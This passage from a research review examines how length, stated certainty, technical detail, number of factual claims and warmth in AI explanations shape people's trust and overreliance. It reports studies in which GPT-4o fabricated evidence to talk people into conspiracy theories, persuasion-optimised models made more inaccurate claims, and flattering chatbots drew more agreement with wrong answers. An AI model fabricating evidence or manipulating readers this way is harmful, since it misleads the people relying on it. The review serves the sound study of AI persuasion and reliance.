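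For 179 of the participants, the models wrote each explanation at one of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The third version, about nine words long, gave the answer and a statement of certainty but no reasons. Participants were more confident after a short explanation than after no reasons, and most confident after a long one. But in the trivia half of Danry and colleagues' experiment, reasons had no detectable effect on belief in false statements.

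The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data were about four times as likely if the true scores were equal as if they differed.

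Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. This is plausible, but the long explanations also contained more reasons, and participants may have read those carefully without being able to assess them. A better test would compare explanations that have extra reasons with explanations padded to the same length. Other research suggests that people like length for its own sake. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites findings that people prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that add an empty label for the thing explained. Danry and colleagues' figures on length are inconsistent with each other, so they aren't evidence either way.

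### Stated certainty

In the same experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The instruction strongly affected readers' confidence with every model, but it sometimes changed the content of the explanation as well as the tone. Asked to explain why it was not sure of a correct answer about colliding carts, GPT-3.5 ended one short explanation by recommending a different answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from weaker arguments rather than hesitant wording.

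In everyday use, models are rarely told how certain to sound, so the researchers also had 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They compared these readers' confidence with the model's own, which users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the option it chooses. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

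The table compares the two kinds of confidence. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. If someone is 90 per cent confident in a set of answers and 60 per cent of them are right, the error for that set is 0.30. The "matched" columns show readers' scores when the stated certainty reflected the model's confidence.

| | Calibration error: model | Readers | Readers, matched | AUC: model | Readers | Readers, matched |
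|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 (Google), exam questions | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers of ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers, although the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Readers were far too confident on the exam questions. On trivia, their confidence was almost as well calibrated as the model's, but they still could not tell which answers were wrong. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about an exam subject were no better at spotting wrong answers than anyone else.

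Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed much of the gap. The researchers tested this by selecting, from ratings they already had, those where a hesitant explanation happened to accompany a low probability, or a confident one a high probability. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high that gave the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the benefit. But for GPT-3.5, the AUC still averaged 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20 across all the cut-offs they tried, both better than with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and different instructions for the wording gave similar results.

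Readers who recognise that an answer is doubtful may still not know a better one. Participants chose the model's option on 82 per cent of the exam questions. On the questions where they chose a different option, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Matched wording did not improve their final answers.

Matched wording offers no protection against a system instructed to defend a false claim, since it can write "I am sure" every time.

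### Technical detail

Irrelevant technical detail can make a poor explanation seem better. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, studied this with explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching perspectives and project their own knowledge onto others. A bad one merely restated the finding, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions added that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain it.

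The participants were 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding a sentence about the brain raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It did not raise experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes other experiments by Weisberg's group in which people compared two explanations directly and usually picked the better one, except when only the worse one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, with or without jargon.

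The result looked doubtful for some years. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that most attempts to replicate it and a similar result for brain images had failed. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, a critical commentary, found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually persuasive. It also noted that the 2008 experiments, which people sometimes cite for that idea, used only text.

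The evidence for text is now stronger. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a small but reliable effect among laypeople. They also cite several studies showing that the extra length of the neuroscience versions does not explain the effect.

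In an online experiment, Väth and colleagues had 430 people rate explanations of 18 findings from −3 to 3. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference given that the bad ones only restated the finding. Adding a sentence about the brain raised ratings mainly among less educated readers. Based on the published coefficients, it raised the ratings of someone with only a high school diploma about as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one did. The effect shrank with education and became negative somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience. These estimates assume, as the study's statistical model did, that the six levels of education are evenly spaced. Unlike the 2008 study, this one did not find that the added sentence helped bad explanations significantly more than good ones.

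The same team had collected ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students in class between 2008 and 2022, using only the finding that people overestimate what others know. Adding the brain sentence lowered ratings of the good explanation and barely changed those of the bad one. The paper gives two different sets of averages for the class, but both show this pattern. The choice of finding probably matters a lot, because ratings in the online experiment varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations.

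People also find an explanation more convincing when it fits what they already believe. In two experiments, Scurich and Shniderman gave people a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Readers judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their beliefs, and rated the same study poorly when it did not. Colombo and colleagues likewise found that people rate a hypothesis as a better explanation when it is already credible.

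The neuroscience experiments do not directly show that technical detail makes people believe falsehoods. In the 2008 materials, even the bad explanations supported true, well-established findings, and participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, not whether the claim was true. Terms like "lyophilization" and "chromatography" may make the vaccine headline more convincing, much as mentioning the frontal lobe makes a circular explanation more satisfying, but these experiments did not test a case like that. Technical language can also put readers off. Väth and colleagues point to research suggesting that clear, simple wording communicates science more effectively.

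### Number of factual claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested which methods of persuasion work best. In three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, language models tried to persuade participants of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

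The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present facts and evidence. The simplest instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion 10.60 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.34 for the simplest instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the person's own views before arguing both did worse than the simplest instruction.

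GPT-4o counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Instructions that led to more claims also tended to make the conversations more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight instructions to compare, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

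Because the researchers randomised the instructions, asking the model for facts must have caused the additional persuasion. But they did not randomise the number of claims, and a model told to present evidence may also write more, stay closer to the topic or sound more authoritative. Any of these could have persuaded people.

Another of their randomised comparisons suggests that the number of claims only partly explains persuasion. In some conversations, a second model chose whichever of at least 12 draft replies it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the gain. This is a rough estimate because the 0.30 comes from a different comparison, but something other than the number of claims probably produced most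 of the gain.

A later experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, varied the amount of text more directly. It compared AI systems with elite debaters whom the researchers had coached using transcripts and practice with the AI. Without restrictions, the AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than the debaters. Its advantage disappeared in conversations where the researchers limited it to a human pace, with replies of about 51 words sent after about 92 seconds. In an earlier experiment in the series, its unrestricted replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once.

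Random assignment makes this good evidence that the restriction reduced persuasion. But the restriction changed length and speed together, so it is unclear whether the number of claims was responsible. After coaching, the debaters made 54 per cent more claims per conversation without becoming detectably more persuasive, but this doesn't settle the question either. They made only 1.6 extra claims, which at 0.30 points each would add about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect.

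Whatever makes fact-filled arguments persuasive, the facts are often wrong. In the 2025 experiments, a model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims and judged 81 per cent of them accurate. For the most persuasive models, asking for facts and evidence lowered that share:

| | Accurate claims with other instructions | Accurate claims when asked for facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
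| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The randomised instruction also caused these drops. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0 per cent of them inaccurate. The 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

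The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information also did not make it significantly more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The effect of false claims may also depend on the subject, since Costello and colleagues found that AI was less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when it had to keep to the truth.

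These experiments show that people favour a policy more when they hear many supporting facts, and that some ways of getting a model to supply those facts also make it less accurate. They cannot measure discernment, because a position such as raising a tax is not true or false in the way a headline is.

### Warmth and conversation

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether a friendly tone makes people more likely to accept a chatbot's answer. Their 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. For the question of which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots,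 and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

About half of the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional language, the opening "Amazing question!" and a closing offer to explore the topic further. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer (coefficient of 0.72, *p* = 0.030). A person who would otherwise agree half the time would agree about two thirds of the time.

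The estimated effect of warmth was almost the same for right answers (0.66, *p* = 0.057) as for wrong ones, so there is little reason to think that warmth affects the two differently, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. Warmth seems to make people more agreeable in general, but even this effect is uncertain, because the estimate for all the answers together was smaller and not statistically significant (0.47, *p* = 0.077).

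The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants checked an answer or on how often they chose the right one. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit these websites. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven people mentioned its warmth, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

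The rewriting made the answers longer as well as warmer, because it added a greeting, a compliment and a closing offer. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that length alone might increase confidence. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so a larger contrast might have had a larger effect. The result needs replication because the study used only six questions, all designed to be confusing, and its participants had agreed to install tracking software.

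Conversation may be persuasive even without a warm tone. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved political opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 per cent. A conversation can answer a person's particular doubts, but it also has room for many more claims than a short message, so the format itself may not be the cause of the difference. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained.

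### How well the features separate true from false

The features were studied in different tasks, so their effect sizes are not comparable. Each feature's effect on readers can still be compared with what it indicates about the explanation's accuracy.

| Feature | Effect on readers | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Raises confidence | Longer explanations did not help readers spot wrong answers |
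| Stated certainty | Strongly raises confidence | Informative when matched to the model's confidence |
| Irrelevant neuroscience | Slightly raises non-experts' satisfaction | None, since the same sentence can accompany a good or bad explanation |
| Many factual claims | Goes with larger changes of opinion | Asking for facts lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models |
| Warmth | May increase agreement | Similar estimates for right and wrong answers |

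Of these features, only stated certainty has good evidence that it can help readers, and only when the system's wording matches its confidence. Even then, readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.69, so they would still often be more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. Logical validity ought to be a better guide than any of these features, but Danry and colleagues' evidence that readers respond to it is weak.

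Readers can check factual claims, unlike length or warmth. An explanation with 22 claims gives them more chances to catch an error than one with five, but few readers will look up all 22. If 30 per cent of the claims in a conversation are inaccurate, a reader who checks three at random has about a one in three chance of finding no errors.

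## Explanations and reliance on AI advice

One reason to have AI systems explain their answers is to help people catch the wrong ones. A doctor who sees the reasons for a recommendation, for example, may notice that they don't fit the patient. This works only if the explanations for wrong answers are noticeably less convincing than the explanations for right ones. If they are equally convincing, people who see explanations will follow the advice more often whether it is right or wrong, and will catch fewer errors than they would without explanations.

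In experiments, explanations have often made people more accepting of AI advice in general, but in some tasks they have reduced overreliance. The difference seems to depend largely on how hard the answer is to check.

### Four possible outcomes

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people followed or rejected AI advice when it was right and when it was wrong, in a preregistered experiment with 240 people. Participants looked at the photographs and specifications of used cars for sale in Germany and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. They also saw a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts had judged the same prices independently, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model was correct on 12 of the 16 cars each person saw.

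The plainest interface showed only the model's overall verdict. The richest one added a verdict based on the photographs alone and another based on the specifications alone, with an explanation for each of the three. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the plainest interface first, then the richest.

| | Followed the advice | Rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | Correct decision: 67.8% → 77.4% | Under-reliance: 32.2% → 22.6% |
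| Advice was wrong | Overreliance: 56.2% → 64.6% | Correct decision: 43.8% → 35.4% |

People followed the model's correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often with the richest interface than with the plainest, and its wrong advice 8.4 points more often. The gap between how often they followed correct and wrong advice grew only from 11.6 to 12.8 points, so they became more willing to agree with the model but barely better at telling when it was wrong.

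Their overall accuracy still rose, from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, because most of the advice was right. For every 100 cars, the extra agreement produced about seven more correct decisions when the advice was right and two more mistakes when it was wrong. If people's behaviour changed in the same way with a worse adviser, the richest interface would lower accuracy once the adviser was right less than about 47 per cent of the time. People who accepted every verdict would have scored 75 per cent, higher than the average with any interface.

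The increase in following right advice is better established than the increase in following wrong advice. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and the differences between interfaces on those verdicts could be due to chance (*p* = 0.22).

### How much of this came from the explanations?

The interfaces differed in more than their explanations, so the table alone can't show how much effect the explanations had. Two other groups help separate that effect from those of the other differences. One saw the overall verdict with an explanation, and the other saw all three verdicts without explanations.

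On average across both kinds of display, explanations raised the rate of following right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent and lowered the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Explanations therefore account for about half of the 9.6-point rise in following right advice, but only about a quarter of the 8.4-point fall in rejecting wrong advice. The separate verdicts account for the rest.

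In these figures, explanations increased agreement with right advice about twice as much as agreement with wrong advice. But Mishra and colleagues detected no difference between the two effects, so the explanations may not have helped people spot errors. The evidence that explanations improved overall accuracy is also weak. The researchers had predicted an improvement and used a one-sided test, which gave *p* = 0.025. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would have given about 0.05.

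The instructions for writing the explanations may have reduced their value as a warning. Each explanation had to be 10 to 60 words long, and the one for the overall verdict could not reveal a conflict between the photographs and the specifications. This kept the experimental conditions separate, but it also removed a cue that might have made a careful reader suspicious. Readers might have responded differently to an explanation in which the photographs looked good but the mileage seemed high for the price.

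When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them to people raised the rate of following right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and lowered the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had arranged for the overall advice to be right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. An explanation that cites several supporting reasons may persuade people in a similar way, if readers treat them as independent confirmation even though they come from one source.

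### Earlier evidence

Before chatbots became common, researchers had noticed that explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in earlier studies that seemed to show explanations helping, the AI system was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people working alone identified deceptive reviews 51.1 per cent of the time, the system 87.0 per cent, and people with the system's help 74.6 per cent. Anything that makes people agree more with such a system will improve their scores, even if they cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.

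To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, with help from a system that was right 84 per cent of the time. In the third, they answered LSAT questions with help from a system that was right 65 per cent of the time. One group saw only the system's answer and its stated confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words or passages that supported the answer. For the LSAT, they were arguments one or two sentences long.

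Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 89 per cent when they saw only the system's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the system also highlighted the words behind its answer. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average.

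Bansal and colleagues found no automated method that could write reasonable explanations for answers to LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote them. For right answers, the researcher shortened the explanations in a test preparation book. For wrong answers, the researcher invented a supporting argument in the same tone and at about the same length. These deceptive explanations made people less accurate than a wrong answer with a confidence score did.

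*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite with LSAT questions, where explanations from a language model helped people reject wrong answers. So the type of question can't be the only reason explanations help in some experiments and mislead in others. The quality of the false arguments may also matter. A person deliberately writing a good argument for a wrong answer can hide its weak point, whereas a model explaining a wrong answer may leave a gap that readers notice. The comparison groups may also have differed, because Bansal and colleagues' participants saw a confidence score even without an explanation, and a low score could already have warned them.

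Book reviews were an exception in Bansal and colleagues' results. When the system misjudged a book review, people who saw highlighted words did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only the system's confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the system's mistakes were easy to see, and participants learned after each review whether they had been correct. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the obvious mistakes and came to rely on the system less, but they did not test this directly.

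### Checking facts with ChatGPT

ChatGPT let researchers test fluent explanations of factual claims. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were true, and all came from a game in which people used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. ChatGPT received ten Wikipedia passages about each claim, judged whether the claim was true and explained why. Its verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time.

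The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group had no help, one read the Wikipedia passages, one read ChatGPT's explanation, one read both, and one read two explanations that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows how often each group judged claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation had given the right verdict.

| | No help | Passages | Explanation | Passages and explanation | Two opposing explanations |
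|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% | 73% |
| ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people were about as accurate with the explanations (74 per cent correct) as with the passages (73 per cent), and took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were correct only 35 per cent of the time, less often than people with no help and less often than if they had guessed at random.

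ChatGPT's explanations included its verdict, and no group saw a verdict alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from the reasons. In Danry and colleagues' headline experiment, most of the effect of a wrong verdict with reasons came from the verdict itself, and the same may be true here. The groups were also small, so the percentages are uncertain.

Participants often wrote that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and had to trust ChatGPT. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so wrong explanations don't seem to have made them stop and think.

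When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American politician and judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then said that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers could see from the explanation alone that these facts supported the claim. Such contradictions accounted for 40.7 per cent of the cases in which people who had only an explanation rejected it when it was wrong.

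A false explanation that is consistent with itself is much harder to catch. Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. He ranked fifth. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue for the claim, it wrote that he ranked third and cited Wikipedia, and nothing in the text showed that the rank was invented.

Showing an argument for each side reduced overreliance. It raised accuracy by 21 points when the ordinary explanation was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when the ordinary explanation was right. Because ChatGPT was right far more often than wrong, accuracy would fall by about six points overall. Si and colleagues found that people mostly chose whichever argument seemed stronger, which helps only if ChatGPT gives the stronger argument for the true side.

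### When explanations reduced overreliance

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. Someone who receives advice can accept it without thinking, work out the answer alone or use the explanation to check the advice. Accepting it takes almost no effort, so people will tend to do that unless checking is easy or a mistake would have serious consequences.

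Suppose a person earns 10 cents for each right answer and the AI system is right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting every answer earns 8 cents per question on average, while checking and correcting every error earns 10. Checking is worthwhile only if the person would do the work for less than 2 cents per question. An explanation that makes checking easier can make it worthwhile, and so can a larger reward. If checking the explanation takes as long as solving the problem, the explanation gives people no new reason to check.

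The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw a highlighted route to that exit. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In the first experiment, 340 people solved easy, medium or hard mazes, on grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the easy ones, as the theory predicts. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but made no detectable difference in the easy or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, so the results only partly supported the theory.

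The next two experiments varied how easy the explanation was to use. For example, a written list of directions ("left, up, right, up") takes more effort to follow than a highlighted line. Easier explanations reduced overreliance more. In the fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned more money. In the fifth, they placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

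These results are good evidence that overreliance depends partly on effort and reward, because the researchers varied both. But the experiments made scepticism easier than it often is with a chatbot. Participants first practised with the system and learned which of its answers were wrong. The researchers also called its answers "suggestions" and stressed that people could reject them. Most importantly, the highlighted route always revealed the mistake, whereas a chatbot's text may give no sign that Joe Torre's rank is made up.

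### Can the reader verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI system's answer. Describing how the system reached its answer isn't enough. The paper adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the system gives, which would account for the many disappointing results with explanations.

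This condition fits most of the experiments. A person can check a highlighted route through a large maze much faster than they can find the route unaided. Highlighted words in a beer review save little work, because a person still has to read the whole review to be sure it is positive. To check an explanation that a car's mileage justifies its price, a buyer has to know what similar cars cost. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, where explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, most participants could not have solved the science and mathematics problems themselves.

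Easily checked facts are useful only if they help readers judge the answer. Readers can confirm in a minute that manufacturers freeze-dry vaccines, for example, but this hardly bears on the vaccine headline. An explanation full of irrelevant but easily confirmed facts may be more misleading than one with no facts to check, since readers who confirm them may feel they have verified the answer.

The verifiability account also has a weakness, because when explanations fail to help in an experiment, it is easy to say afterwards that the answers must have been hard to verify. In the maze experiments, the researchers avoided this problem by setting the difficulty in advance, but they tested only one artificial task. A better test would measure how long people take to check different kinds of answers, then use those times to predict where explanations will help. LSAT questions would be a good first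 case because existing results on them conflict.

The evidence from broader reviews is mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. They classified the effect of the interventions, which included explanations, as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that explanations did not improve it further on average. Explanations may help when the advice is right and do similar harm when it is wrong, or they may usually have no effect.

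### Medical decisions

Doctors may be better placed than crowdworkers to check an explanation, since they have expert knowledge and can compare it with a scan or a patient's records. Mishra and colleagues mention research in which clinicians accepted AI-generated findings about an image more readily than the system's synthesis of them, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves. However, this preference doesn't show that they catch more errors.

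Studies of medical accuracy often have the same limitation as the early studies of deceptive reviews. Bansal and colleagues describe a study on predicting hypoxemia, a dangerously low level of oxygen in the blood. On the AUC scale, where guessing scores 0.5, people scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with an AI system's predictions and explanations. The system alone scored 0.81. People could have improved this much just by following the system more often, so the result doesn't show that anyone used the explanations to find its mistakes.

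The effect also seems to depend on experience. Mishra and colleagues cite a skin cancer study in which more detailed AI output helped less experienced people most, and an X-ray study in which physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited from correct advice with explanations. Less experienced doctors have more to gain from correct advice, but they are also less able to recognise a wrong explanation. A medical system could therefore improve their average accuracy while making its own errors harder to catch, and only separate results for wrong advice would reveal this.

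### Giving up "I don't know"

The studies so far mostly asked people to choose between fixed answers. Outside the laboratory, people can also say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, a language model, nearly always got wrong.

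In the first experiment, people could send each question to the model. In the next three, people who asked for advice saw one of three answers that the researchers had recorded from the model. In the last, a recorded answer appeared automatically. Three experiments also included groups who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the average share of questions that people declined to answer and the share they answered correctly.

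| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, no reward | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, reward and penalty | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no reward | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, reward and penalty | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice), no reward | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice), reward and penalty | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

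AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every version. It also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, since people without AI answered fewer questions but got more of them right. In the second experiment, where people rated their confidence from 0 to 100, AI advice raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 without a reward and from 37.7 to 73.5 with one.

The reward and penalty made people more careful, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory predicts. When AI was available, people asked for advice less often and answered more questions correctly, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI did. Under these payments, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. In the second experiment, people with AI advice were right 17 per cent of the time. At the average rates, they would lose about 38 cents over the six questions,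 compared with 7 cents for people without AI.

Trusting the advice may have been reasonable. The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, and participants had no way of knowing this. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer commercial models frequently answered five of the six questions correctly. Fok distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by whether the strategy was sensible. People who usually get good answers from chatbots may have been following a sensible strategy that failed here. The experiments don't show whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily if they had seen the system make errors, or whether they would learn to give that answer again over repeated conversations.

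The 18 recorded pieces of advice were one or two sentences long and usually stated a wrong answer with some added detail, such as that the team wore bright yellow shirts with black trim and black shorts. Only a few included anything like a reason, such as that a crocodile on the bow of a pirate ship "ties into the film's Egyptian setting". No group saw an answer without the added detail, so the experiments can't show whether the detail made the advice more convincing.

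The scores suggest that many people copied what they saw. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the recorded answers as incorrect, but at least two of the 18 contained a response that their scoring accepted. One said that a turtle was green, and another said that the team's uniforms were white with blue trim, when "white" was enough to be counted correct. Someone who copied the main answer every time would be right about 11 per cent of the time, close to the 7 to 11 per cent that people with AI advice scored when accuracy earned them nothing. So few people declined to answer that fuller explanations could hardly have reduced "I don't know" responses further, but they might have made the wrong answers harder to give up once money was at stake.

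## Arguing for falsehoods in conversation

Most of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments used recorded answers, which could not respond to a reader's doubts. In a conversation, someone who doubts a claim can say why, and the model can answer the objection, replace a reason that failed to convince, or build on something the person already believes. Someone writing an explanation in advance has to anticipate those doubts. But listeners in a conversation also have a chance to expose a falsehood by asking for details that the model must invent or pointing out that two of its statements conflict.

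Some experiments have found that true claims are easier to defend in conversation than false ones, and others have found no difference. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how sure the listeners were beforehand and what the researchers told the model to do.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. Only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 continued, so their belief could rise or fall. A language model then received the participant's description as the first message and argued either that the theory was true or that it was false. In three experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for its side. Participants typically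 sent four or five messages.

In Study 1, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o after removing nearly all its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The data are compatible with anything from a one-point advantage for arguing against the theories to a four-point advantage for arguing for them, so any average advantage for the truth was probably small.

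In Study 2, the ordinary version of GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against them. One participant thought the government might be spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and put the chance at 49 per cent. GPT-4o agreed and made up evidence. Over the conversation, the participant went from voicing a tentative worry to calling for people to stand up to those in power, and ended at 99 per cent. Costello and colleagues chose this extreme case as an illustration.

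Arguments for and against a theory changed belief by similar amounts on average, but the individual changes followed different patterns. In Study 1, 16 per cent of those who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points towards disbelief, while only 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it moved that far towards belief. Arguing for a theory more often produced small changes. It seems to have convinced many people that the theory might have some merit, whereas arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern with newer models in Study 4.

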